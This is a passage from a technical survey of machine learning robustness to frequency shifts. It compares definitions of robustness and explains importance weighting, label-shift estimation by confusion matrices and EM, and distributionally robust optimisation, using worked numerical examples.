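*Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) builds on this definition and describes robustness and generalisation as complements. The target is always predictive performance, the modifier is always the input data, and only a fall in performance counts against the model. The two definitions can therefore give different results when conditions become easier. If the rare group's share fell from 50% to 5%, accuracy would rise by 16.7 points. With a tolerance of 10 points, the model would fail Freiesleben and Grote's test but pass Ben Braiek and Khomh's.

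Both works hold that i.i.d. generalisation is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The insufficiency is clear from Waterbirds. The necessity, however, does not follow from either definition. Consider three models, of which A is the familiar one:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the common group | 97% | 60% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the rare group | 60% | 60% | 80% |
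| Average when the rare group is 5% of the data | 95.2% | 60% | 93.3% |
| Average when it is 50% | 78.5% | 60% | 87% |
| Change | −16.7 points | 0 | −6.3 points |
| Accuracy after the shift divided by accuracy before | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Model B's performance does not change with the mixture, so it satisfies the formula with a tolerance of zero. But it is of little use, and model A is more accurate for every mixture except the one that contains only the rare group, where the two tie. Model B still ranks first on the ratio in the last row, which is one of the robustness scores that Ben Braiek and Khomh list.

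Freiesleben and Grote address this by saying that analysing robustness is meaningful only for a model that already generalises well enough. This is sensible, but it adds a condition, and someone has to decide what counts as well enough. A simple way is to set a minimum accuracy across the whole domain. If the rare group's share may rise to 50% and accuracy must stay above 75%, A and C pass and B fails.

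*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict trajectories, handles the same problem by reporting two scores. The quality score compares a model's error with that of a naive baseline, and the stability score compares the model's error with that of the same model trained without the controlled shift. Each score is the reference's error divided by the model's error, averaged over the shifted test conditions, so a value above 1 means that the model did better than the reference. A model like B could have a respectable stability score but would have a low quality score.

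Ben Braiek and Khomh also give shortcut learning as a reason why models fail to generalise under i.i.d. conditions. This is right when the shortcut exists in the training sample only by chance. But in Waterbirds, the shortcut works just as well on new photographs with the same proportions, so good i.i.d. generalisation cannot rule it out, however large the test set.

### A theorem that equates the two

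*Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) proves that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". The theorem uses "robust" in an unusual sense, so it does not by itself prove the inclusive position.

Their basic definition divides the space of possible examples into K cells, chosen before anyone sees the training data. The algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if, whenever a new example falls in the same cell as a training example, the model's losses on the two differ by at most ε. A classifier whose decision boundary stays a certain distance away from every training example satisfies this with ε = 0, provided the cells are small enough. If the loss is never larger than M, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

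$$|R(f)-R_{\text{emp}}(f)|\le\varepsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The proof splits the gap between the true risk and the training loss into two parts. Within each cell, new examples have almost the same loss as the training examples, which contributes at most ε. The rest arises because the cells' shares of a random sample usually differ from their true probabilities. The square-root term bounds this sampling error. With 100 cells, 50,000 examples, M = 1 and δ = 5%, it is about 0.054. For high-dimensional inputs such as photographs, the number of small cells needed can grow exponentially with the dimension, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

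So even ordinary generalisation involves a small change in frequencies, between the sample and the distribution that produced it. A real frequency shift adds a second change that does not shrink as n grows. Xu and Mannor left the case of mismatched training and test distributions as a conjecture, expecting a similar bound with an extra term for the difference between the two. The steps of their proof in fact lead to one. If α_i and β_i are the shares of cell i in the training distribution and in use, then

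$$|R_{\text{use}}(f)-R_{\text{emp}}(f)|\le\varepsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+M\sum_{i=1}^{K}|\beta_i-\alpha_i|$$

This bound is very cautious. If the cells were the two groups of the running example, the last term would be 90 percentage points (0.9), but the actual change is 16.7 points. The bound allows for a loss of zero on one group and M on the other, while the exact calculation uses the actual gap between them.

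The equivalence theorem concerns weak robustness, a weaker property than (K, ε)-robustness. It compares the training loss with the average loss on a fresh test sample of the same size, drawn from the same distribution. An algorithm is weakly robust if, as the sample size n grows, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most a vanishing amount, even on the worst sample in a collection whose total probability approaches one. An algorithm generalises, in Xu and Mannor's sense, if the expected loss on a new example is eventually no higher than the training loss. The two properties are equivalent because the average loss over a large sample is almost always close to the expected loss.

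This equivalence does not involve a change of distribution. Suppose an algorithm's models settle at model A's accuracy on each group, both in training and on new data. The algorithm generalises and is weakly robust, but its average accuracy still falls when the rare group grows. The theorem therefore supports the inclusive position only for people who already use "robustness" to mean reliability on new samples from the same distribution.

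### Whether accuracy can measure robustness

Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, criticise the usual practice of measuring robustness by accuracy on shifted data. They argue that accuracy measures how well a model does a task, and that nobody has given a theoretical justification for using it to measure robustness to covariate shift. Suppose a change in lighting makes a model misclassify 50 photographs it used to get right and correctly classify 50 it used to get wrong. Its accuracy stays the same, although 100 of its predictions have changed.

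Their alternative, Posterior Agreement, scores how well the model's probabilistic outputs agree across two sets of data. They tested it on adversarial attacks and on models trained to work in new domains, varying the size of the shift and the proportion of examples affected. They report that it discriminated between models better than accuracy-based measures did and needed no labels. But because it ignores labels, it would give the same score to consistently right and consistently wrong predictions, so it cannot by itself distinguish model B from a good model. A frequency shift changes how often each kind of prediction occurs, which group accuracies describe directly, but does not change a fixed model's individual predictions.

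*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on one criterion. It compares two models with similar errors on data from the training period and on later data, similar calibration (the match between stated uncertainty and actual error), and a similar decline in performance as noise increases. Standard evaluation would treat them as interchangeable. The paper points out that this robustness is a property of each fixed model and does not guarantee that models from different training runs will agree.

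### A limit on any precise definition

Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, asks how much anyone could hope for from a definition of robustness, whatever its details. The method is to list principles that a definition should satisfy and derive their consequences. A model shows a behaviour robustly on an input if it shows the same behaviour on all relevantly similar inputs. Hornischer proves that four principles, each plausible when taken separately, together imply that only trivial behaviour is trustworthy, meaning behaviour that the model shows on every input or on none. The principles are:

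- **Factivity:** if a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- **Robustness:** every trustworthy behaviour is robust wherever it occurs.
- **Countermodels:** if a trustworthy behaviour does not occur on every input, there is some input on which the model robustly fails to show it.
- **Moore-closure:** if a behaviour is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that nobody can easily trick the model into showing it when it currently does not.

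The idea is easier to see in a special case with simpler assumptions. Suppose that "relevantly similar" means closer than a fixed distance, and that a realistic picture of a 2 can change gradually into a realistic picture of a 3 while staying realistic. Suppose also that whenever the model classifies a picture as a 2, it does so robustly. If it classifies the first picture as a 2, it must also classify the next one as a 2, and so on until it classifies the 3 as a 2. A model that distinguishes the digits has to change its answer somewhere along the way, and its answer cannot be robust near that point.

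The same argument applies to proportions. Model A is at least 90% accurate when the rare group makes up less than about 19% of the data. If robustness means that this property still holds after any change of one percentage point in the group's share, it isn't robust at 18.5%. An accuracy threshold is robust at every share where the model meets it only if the threshold is 60% or less, which the model always meets, or above 97%, which it never meets. Freiesleben and Grote's definition avoids this problem because it starts from one set of proportions and allows changes only within a stated domain.

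Hornischer considers three ways of making robustness precise. The first uses the same range of safe changes for every input, which satisfies all four principles and is therefore trivial. The second lets the range vary between inputs. It avoids triviality by giving up the countermodels principle, but Hornischer finds it too weak because the range might be extremely small. The third is probabilistic and also gives up that principle, and Hornischer considers it a promising start. Robustness can therefore still be defined, but the theorem rules out a non-trivial definition that satisfies all four principles.

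### Accuracy before and after a shift

However robustness is defined, researchers can measure whether models that do better on ordinary test data also do better after a shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They were dissatisfied with both obvious measures of robustness, which are accuracy after the shift and the drop in accuracy. If one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%, the second is more accurate after the shift, but the first lost much less accuracy. A method that only improves a model's general accuracy can also appear to make it robust.

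Their solution was to ask how accurate a model is after the shift compared with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. They took 78 standard models, with no special training for robustness, and plotted accuracy on the shifted data against accuracy on the original data. After rescaling both axes with a logit transformation, log(p/(1 − p)), they fitted a straight line. If B is the resulting prediction, the effective robustness of a model f is

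$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-B\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. A second measure, relative robustness, is the change in a model's accuracy on shifted data when engineers apply a method to it. Taori and colleagues say that a useful method should make both measures positive.

The lines fitted the standard models closely. The share of variation explained (r²) was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, an attempt to recreate the ImageNet test set. It was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. The worst fit may reflect categories that matched ImageNet's poorly, and the video sets were also small. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) reported strong linear relations across a wider range of datasets and shifts, though exceptions included some artificial image corruptions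 and a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals.

The best empirical argument for the inclusive position is that standard models' ordinary test accuracy predicted nearly all of the differences in their accuracy on ImageNetV2. But all the models still lost accuracy under the shift. The high r² means that the loss was predictable, but it doesn't measure the size of the loss.

Most methods designed to improve robustness left models close to the line. Models trained on much more data were the main exception, but their gains were small and inconsistent. One model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, meaning its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the predicted 8.6. Another trained on the same images had an effective robustness of −0.23. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise was only weakly correlated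 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24.

Some real models behaved rather like model B. Taori and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of several neighbouring video frames, which people can barely tell apart. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of the video sets, so they were more stable than expected from their ordinary accuracy. But their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, because the training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that they did worse on the difficult frames than standard networks.

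The straight line also depends on how people choose the shifted data. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 network misclassified, and the relation bends sharply at that network's ImageNet accuracy. Less accurate models scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

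For some shifts, the linear relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data is weak before models are adapted. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* gives an example where accuracy on the original data explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data. Adapting each model to the unlabelled inputs it received in use raised this to nearly 100%. The paper reports stronger linear relations after adaptation across nine shifts, seven adaptation methods and more than 40 network designs. The strength of the relation therefore depends on how models are adapted after training as well as on the pair of datasets.

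There is a clear reason to expect exceptions under frequency shifts. If models that do better on the common group also do better on the rare one, their average accuracies before and after the shift rise together. But some models may gain accuracy on the common group by relying on a shortcut, which can make them less accurate on the rare group. Model A beats model C by 1.9 points when the rare group is 5% of the data and loses to it by 8.5 points when the groups are equally common. Someone who chose between them by ordinary test accuracy would pick the wrong one for the new proportions.

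A frequency shift can also have almost no effect on accuracy. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) changed the proportions of classes in the training data and measured accuracy on the original test set. The largest change, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.29 nats between the old and new class proportions, lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average. Adding moderate noise to the inputs lowered it by about 2 points, and slightly stronger noise by up to about 20. The paper calls the noise covariate shift, but noisy images may be new inputs rather than familiar ones in new proportions. The class imbalances were also mild compared with the group imbalances in Waterbirds, and involved classes alone, without the rare combinations of class and background that let a model rely on a shortcut.

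## First view: estimate the new frequencies and correct for them

The first school treats frequency shift as a problem of estimation. For a classifier with ten classes, label shift involves only nine unknown numbers, because the ten class shares add up to one. Unlabelled examples from the new setting carry information about these numbers, and a hospital or an email provider collects such examples anyway. A developer who knows the new shares can calculate how well an existing model will do, correct its predicted probabilities, or train a new model for the new mixture. A model built to withstand many mixtures cannot beat the best model for the mixture that occurs.

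### Weighting the training loss

An example's importance weight is w = P_use/P_train. If the loss on each training example counts w times, the expected training loss equals the risk in use:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w\,L]=\sum_{x,y}P_{\text{train}}(x,y)\,\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x,y)}{P_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\,L(y,f(x))=\sum_{x,y}P_{\text{use}}(x,y)\,L(y,f(x))=R_{\text{use}}(f)$$

The training probabilities cancel if none of them is zero where P_use is positive. The weight depends only on the input under covariate shift and only on the class under label shift. In the mixture notation, every example in group g has the weight β_g/α_g.

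If the proportions of common and rare examples move from 95/5 to 50/50, common examples get a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.526, and rare ones get a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10. For the model that is 97% accurate on the common group and 60% accurate on the rare one, the weighted error on the old data is 0.95 × 0.526 × 3% + 0.05 × 10 × 40%, or 21.5%. This matches the model's 78.5% accuracy under the new mixture. The developer can also train with the weights by minimising the weighted average loss.

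### When weights help

The identity does not guarantee that weighting produces a better model. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that the benefit depends on whether the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between input and output. A misspecified model cannot fit every input exactly, and the weights determine which inputs it fits more closely.

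Suppose a model predicts how many days patients stay in hospital, but can only give one number for everybody. The common group stays 10 days on average and the rare group 20. If 95% of the training patients are from the common group, minimising the squared error gives a prediction of 10.5 days. The best single number for an equal mix is 15, which is what the model predicts if the training examples are weighted to match that mix. A model that can give each group its own number will predict 10 and 20 days with or without weights.

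Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of university slides, derives the general result in one line. If the true parameters are θ*, then at every single input x they have the highest expected log-likelihood:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta}(y\mid x)\big]=\text{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\ \ge\ 0$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the right is never negative. Parameters that are best at every input are also best on average, however often each input occurs. With enough data, unweighted training therefore finds the right model, and Shimodaira proved that equal weights are optimal in this case. Large neural networks are flexible enough to fit almost anything, so weighting may not help them either, and experiments have found that weights can lose their effect on these networks.

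### What weights cost

Weights also make the trained model noisier. If 1,000 training examples are split 95/5, only 50 are rare, and after reweighting to 50/50 these 50 carry half of the total weight. If single observations have variance σ², the variance of their weighted average is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2],\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]=\sum_g\frac{\beta_g^2}{\alpha_g}=0.95\times0.526^2+0.05\times10^2\approx5.26$$

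The weighted average is therefore as noisy as a plain average of 1,000/5.26, or about 190, examples. Reweighting in the other direction, from 50/50 to 95/5, loses less precision because neither group starts out scarce. The weighted average of 1,000 examples is then as noisy as a plain average of about 552.

In the hospital example, the unweighted prediction is 4.5 days too low for the new mixture, and removing an error that large justifies some added noise. But suppose the two groups' averages differ by a smaller amount, Δ. The unweighted prediction is then off by 0.45Δ on average, with a variance of σ²/1,000, while the weighted one is right on average but has a variance of σ²/190. Weighting therefore gives a lower mean squared error only if Δ is more than about 0.15σ. With 100,000 examples, that threshold falls to about 0.015σ.

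Shimodaira found that the best weights at moderate sample sizes lie between equal weights and full weights, and proposed choosing the weights with an information criterion that estimates the expected loss. A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. In the two-group example, λ = 0.5 gives the rare group about 19% of the total weight instead of 50%, but keeps about as much information as 718 examples would provide. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best power depends on the severity of the shift, the size of the largest weights, the accuracy of the estimated weights, the noise and the degree of misspecification. Developers rarely know all of these.

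Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turned this cost into a guarantee. Let losses lie between 0 and 1, let M be the largest weight, and let d₂ stand for the average squared weight, which is 5.26 in the example. For a model f fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

$$R_{\text{use}}(f)\ \le\ \widehat R_w(f)+\frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

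The risk in use is at most the weighted training loss plus two penalties. The first grows with the largest weight and shrinks quickly as data accumulate, while the second grows with the square root of the average squared weight and shrinks more slowly. With 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the penalties total 19.8 percentage points in the two-group example, compared with 7.9 if the proportions had stayed the same. When choosing among a finite set of models, one adds the logarithm of their number to ln(1/δ). Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √((d₂ − 1)/n) for sets of models that include one that is always wrong, so the dependence on d₂ is not just a weakness of the proof.

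The first penalty is infinite if the weights have no upper limit, which can happen in simple cases. Suppose inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in training and 10 in use. The few training points far from the centre then have enormous weights. The most extreme of n points has a weight of order n^0.99, so a handful of points determine which model is selected in training. Cortes and colleagues show that learning is still possible if the average squared weight is finite. For bell curves, this requires the standard deviation in training to be more than about 0.71 times that in use. In their experiment, learning was fast when this ratio was 0.75, but at 0.3 the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 training examples.

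Practitioners often cap the largest weights to limit the noise. In the same experiment, with a spread ratio of 0.75, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the model worse. Averaging the weights within bands of similar size worked better than using the exact weights. However, the weights in this experiment were known exactly, and Cortes and colleagues expect capping to be more useful when large weights result from estimation errors.

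### Estimating the weights from old and new inputs

Under covariate shift, the weight P_use(x)/P_train(x) depends on the input, and developers have to estimate it from examples. Estimating the two densities separately and then dividing them tends to work poorly because density estimation is hard, as *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* explains.

A classifier that separates old inputs from new ones can estimate the ratio directly. The developer pools n training inputs with m inputs from the new setting, marks each as old or new, and trains a classifier to output the probability c(x) that an input is new. No disease labels or object names are necessary for this step. By Bayes' rule,

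$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}=\frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

With 1,000 old and 1,000 new inputs in the two-group example, the rare group contributes 50 old inputs and 500 new ones. A good classifier should therefore output 500/550, or about 0.91, for a rare input, which gives odds of 10, the correct weight. For a common input it should output about 0.34, which gives a weight of 0.526.

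The formula is exact if the classifier's probabilities are exact. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) object that nobody has shown the weights will be correct when the classifier is a logistic regression. Errors in the probabilities matter most where the weights are largest. With samples of equal size, changing the output from 0.99 to 0.995 raises the weight from 99 to 199.

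Other methods fit the ratio itself. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) reviews several, including the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, which looks for the function with the highest average logarithm on the new inputs while keeping its average on the old inputs at one. If the two distributions are very different, telescoping estimation splits the ratio into a product of smaller ratios between intermediate distributions.

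Much of this theory assumed that the weights were bounded or already known. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) drops both assumptions and studies how to estimate weights that have no upper limit. Such theory can describe how fast an estimate improves with more data, but examples are still missing where the weights are large.

### Correcting a predicted probability

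Label shift is an easier problem because there is only one weight per class, however complicated the inputs are. It also allows a correction without retraining. Let s_y(x) be the model's probability for class y, and let π_y and π′_y be the share of that class in training and in use. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula as

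$$P_{\text{use}}(y\mid x)=\frac{(\pi'_y/\pi_y)\,s_y(x)}{\sum_c(\pi'_c/\pi_c)\,s_c(x)}$$

Each probability is multiplied by its class's weight, and the denominator makes the results add up to one. For two classes, this is the odds formula for moving a treatment threshold. If prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, the weights are 0.04 for sick people and 1.96 for healthy ones. A score of 0.9 then becomes

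$$\frac{0.04\times0.9}{0.04\times0.9+1.96\times0.1}=\frac{0.036}{0.232}\approx0.155$$

This is also the share of alarms that are correct in the worked example of the disease test at 2% prevalence. A patient now has to score above 0.98 for disease to be more likely than not.

### Recovering the prevalence from the alarms

The correction requires the new prevalence, which the developer usually does not know. The share of people the test flags is a poor estimate of it. At 2% prevalence, the disease test, which has 90% sensitivity and specificity, flags 11.6% of people, nearly six times the true prevalence.

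But the developer knows how often the test makes each kind of mistake. The confusion matrix records how often each combination of prediction and true class occurs in labelled data. At 50% prevalence, 45% of people are sick and flagged, 5% are sick and cleared, 5% are healthy and flagged, and 45% are healthy and cleared. Under label shift, the test still flags the same fraction of each class, so the new shares of flagged and cleared people satisfy

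$$0.45\,w_{\text{sick}}+0.05\,w_{\text{healthy}}=0.116$$

$$0.05\,w_{\text{sick}}+0.45\,w_{\text{healthy}}=0.884$$

The solution is w_sick = 0.04 and w_healthy = 1.96. Multiplying each weight by the training share of 50% gives 2% sick and 98% healthy, which recovers the prevalence without any new diagnoses.

With k classes there are k equations of this kind. If C is the confusion matrix and μ lists the share of each prediction in the new data, the weights are w = C⁻¹μ. Lipton and colleagues call this method black-box shift estimation, because it needs only the classifier's predictions. They credit a version of the idea to epidemiologists in 1966. Lipton and colleagues added a proof that it works with any classifier that meets their conditions, even a biased or inaccurate one, and applied it to images. They retrain the classifier with the estimated weights.

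Their error bound shows what the accuracy of the estimate depends on. For n labelled and m unlabelled examples,

$$\lVert\hat w-w\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{C_0}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2\ln n}{n}+\frac{k\ln m}{m}\right)$$

where C₀ is a constant and σ_min, the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, measures how well the predictions separate the classes. It is 0.4 for the disease test. It would be 0.1 for a test with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and 0 for a coin toss. The bound also grows with the size of the true weights. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend collecting equal numbers of each class if the future proportions are unknown.

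The estimate for the disease test is noisy at low prevalence. If the error rates are known exactly and 1,000 new patients take the test, the share of alarms has a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point. Dividing by the difference between the two flagging rates, 0.9 − 0.1, gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for the prevalence, whose true value is 2%. With 100 patients, there would be fewer than 10 alarms about a quarter of the time, and the equations would then give a negative prevalence. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, because a negative weight would reward the model for mistakes.

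They tested the method on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, changing the class proportions artificially. On the digits, its error fell faster with more data than kernel mean matching's did. Kernel mean matching compares whole distributions of inputs, and it could handle only about 8,000 examples in their experiments. Their method did worse than the baseline when the dataset was extremely small, because they had to reserve half the data for estimating the weights.

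### Re-estimating the prevalence in rounds

Saerens and colleagues had earlier proposed a different estimator, based on expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a statistical model when some of the data are missing. Here the missing data are the new examples' labels. The procedure starts from the training shares and repeats two steps:

1. Correct the model's probabilities for every new example, using the current estimate of the class shares.
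2. Average the corrected probabilities over all the new examples, and take these averages as the new estimate.

Suppose the model in the disease test gives a probability of 0.9 to people it flags and 0.1 to people it clears, which is correct at 50% prevalence. If the starting estimate is 50%, the average probability over the new patients is 0.116 × 0.9 + 0.884 × 0.1, or 19.3%. Correcting all the probabilities for a prevalence of 19.3% and averaging again gives 10.2%. The next two rounds give 7.0% and 5.4%, and the estimate settles at 2%. At that prevalence, the corrected probabilities are about 15.5% for flagged people and 0.2% for cleared people, and their average over the patients is again 2%, so further rounds don't change the estimate.

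Each round makes the new inputs more probable under the model, so the procedure looks for the weights with the highest likelihood:

$$\hat w=\arg\max_w\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\sum_y w_y\,s_y(x_i)\qquad\text{subject to }w_y\ge0,\ \sum_y w_y\pi_y=1$$

Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum. Later researchers noticed that the function it maximizes is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one.

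Saerens and colleagues tested both estimators on three medical datasets. They trained small neural networks on 50 cases of each class and applied them to test sets in which one class made up 20%:

| | Diabetes | Breast cancer | Liver disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM estimate of the 20% share | 24.8% | 18.0% | 24.6% |
| Confusion-matrix estimate | 31.3% | 26.2% | 21.5% |
| Accuracy without correction | 67.4% | 91.3% | 68.0% |
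| Accuracy after EM | 76.3% | 92.0% | 75.7% |
| Accuracy after confusion-matrix correction | 74.4% | 92.1% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy with the true share | 78.3% | 92.6% | 79.1% |

Correcting with either estimate achieved most of the accuracy gain possible with the true share on two of the datasets, and about half or more on the third. On the diabetes data, correcting with an estimate that was 11 points too high still raised accuracy by 7 points. Correction is slightly harmful when the shares have not changed. On an artificial dataset with the same proportions in training and test, EM lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore suggest a statistical test for whether the shares have changed before correcting.

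### Choosing between the estimators

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explained why the likelihood method often does better and sometimes does much worse. Its performance depends mainly on whether the model is calibrated, meaning that among all examples given the same predicted probabilities, the classes occur with those probabilities. Neural networks are usually not calibrated after ordinary training.

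Suppose the model in the disease test makes the same decisions as before, but reports probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 where 0.9 and 0.1 would be correct. The likelihood method then estimates the prevalence π by solving 0.95π + 0.05(1 − π) = 11.6%, which gives 7.3% instead of 2%. The confusion-matrix method still gives 2%, because it uses the model's measured error rates rather than its reported probabilities.

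If the probabilities are calibrated, the likelihood method has an advantage because it uses the difference between a patient who scores 0.51 and one who scores 0.99. A confusion matrix counts both patients simply as flagged. Garg and colleagues calibrated their networks with bias-corrected temperature scaling, which rescales the network's outputs and adds an adjustment for each class, using labelled examples held back from training. After this calibration, the likelihood method's mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than that of the confusion-matrix methods in simulations and on two image datasets, depending on the size of the shift.

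To test whether the gain came from the likelihood formula or from the finer information, they also ran the likelihood method on probabilities derived from the confusion matrix. Its performance fell to about that of black-box shift estimation. In another simulation, they averaged the true probabilities within bins, and the error fell as they used more bins. The advantage therefore comes from the finer information. But with real data, very fine calibration can overfit the held-back examples.

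Garg and colleagues also prove that the estimate converges to the true weights if the probabilities are calibrated and the confusion matrix is invertible. One part of the error shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of unlabelled examples. The other part is proportional to the calibration error, so more unlabelled data cannot remove it.

This ranking has held up. Zhang (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, still describes EM with bias-corrected calibration as the best earlier method, and reports that a new method consistently beats it on the same two image datasets, under different calibrations and sizes of shift. These datasets are small and familiar. Experiments on label shift estimation also generally create the shift by resampling, which guarantees that the classes themselves stay the same, so the results show which estimator is best when that assumption holds.

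*From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) constructs confidence regions for the weights that are valid for finite samples. These help because a small error in the prevalence can greatly change a corrected probability. With 1,000 new patients, a rough 95% interval for the prevalence in the disease test runs from 0 to 4.5%. A score of 0.9 could then mean any risk from 0 to about 30%, although the point estimate of the risk is 15.5%. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) deals with numerical outputs, such as length of stay. The weight is then a function instead of a short list, and estimating it means solving an ill-posed equation, in which small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution. The paper analyses how these errors affect the final predictions.

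### What the estimates assume

The label-shift estimators assume that every class that occurs in use also occurs in training. They also assume that the confusion matrix is invertible, so that different class shares produce different patterns of predictions. Developers can check invertibility on labelled training data. If a classifier never predicts a rare class, Lipton and colleagues suggest using its probabilities instead of its decisions, or merging classes it cannot distinguish.

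The third assumption, that each class stays the same, is harder to check, and when it fails, the estimate can be wrong with no sign of a problem. If the test's specificity falls from 90% to 89% in the new clinic, it flags 12.6% of people, and the estimated prevalence is 3.2% instead of 2%. A change in the mix of groups within a class can also distort the estimate. For example, when cows become common on sand, a classifier may mistake more cows for camels. If the training data record the background, a developer can treat each combination of animal and background as a separate class and estimate four shares instead of two. This requires enough labelled examples of each combination to measure the classifier's mistakes on it.

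Lipton and colleagues propose a partial check. If only label shift has occurred, the old inputs should resemble the new ones after reweighting by the estimated weights, apart from sampling error. The check can't help if the only input is a positive or negative test result. Suppose the share of positive results falls from 50% to 11.6%. Under label shift, the prevalence is 2% and a positive result means a 15.5% chance of disease. Under covariate shift, the prevalence is 19.3% and a positive result still means a 90% chance. Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly. Diagnosing 100 of the people who tested positive would show which is right, since about 90 would be sick under covariate shift and about 16 under label shift.

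## Second view: train one model that holds up under any mixture

Correcting a model for new frequencies requires examples from the new setting. A developer who sends one model to hundreds of hospitals may have none, and the mixture at each hospital may keep changing. The second school therefore trains the model in advance to handle every mixture in a chosen set.

Models A and C, compared earlier, show the trade-off. Model A is 97% accurate on the common group and 60% on the rare one, while model C is 94% and 80% accurate. Model A has the higher average accuracy as long as the rare group makes up less than about 13% of the data, so it is the better choice for a developer who knows that the share will stay at 5%. If the share is unknown, choosing C lowers average accuracy by at most 3 percentage points and may raise it by as many as 20.

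### Choosing a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) makes this kind of choice during training. If 𝒬 is the set of distributions to prepare for, the objective is

$$\min_f\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(y,f(x))\big]$$

The maximum is a model's average loss under the worst distribution in the set 𝒬, and training minimises this maximum. ERM is the special case where 𝒬 contains only the training distribution. A larger set covers more possible shifts, but the model may lose accuracy to do well under distributions that never occur.

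If nobody has labelled the groups, developers can train the model to perform well on every distribution Q within some distance of the training distribution P. A common family of distances is the f-divergences, D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(Q/P)], where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ratio Q/P is the importance weight, so these sets contain only reweighted versions of P, with no inputs from outside its support.

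The simplest set puts a cap on the weights. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, write the resulting worst case for N examples with losses ℓ_i as

$$\max_q\ \sum_{i=1}^N q_i\,\ell_i\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i q_i=1,\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha N}$$

The maximum puts as much weight as possible on the largest losses, so it equals the average loss over the worst fraction α of the examples. With ten examples and α = 20%, it is the average of the two largest losses. Statisticians call this quantity the conditional value at risk (CVaR). No group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data can have a higher average loss. A developer can therefore limit the average loss of every such group without knowing what the groups are.

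### Users who leave

A model can also cause the frequency shift that harms it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that retrain on their own users' data. People who get poor results tend to leave, so their group supplies less data for the next model, which may then serve the group even worse. If λ_k is the expected number of users in group k, R_k the group's risk, ν(R_k) the fraction who stay and b_k the number of newcomers per round, then

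$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k$$

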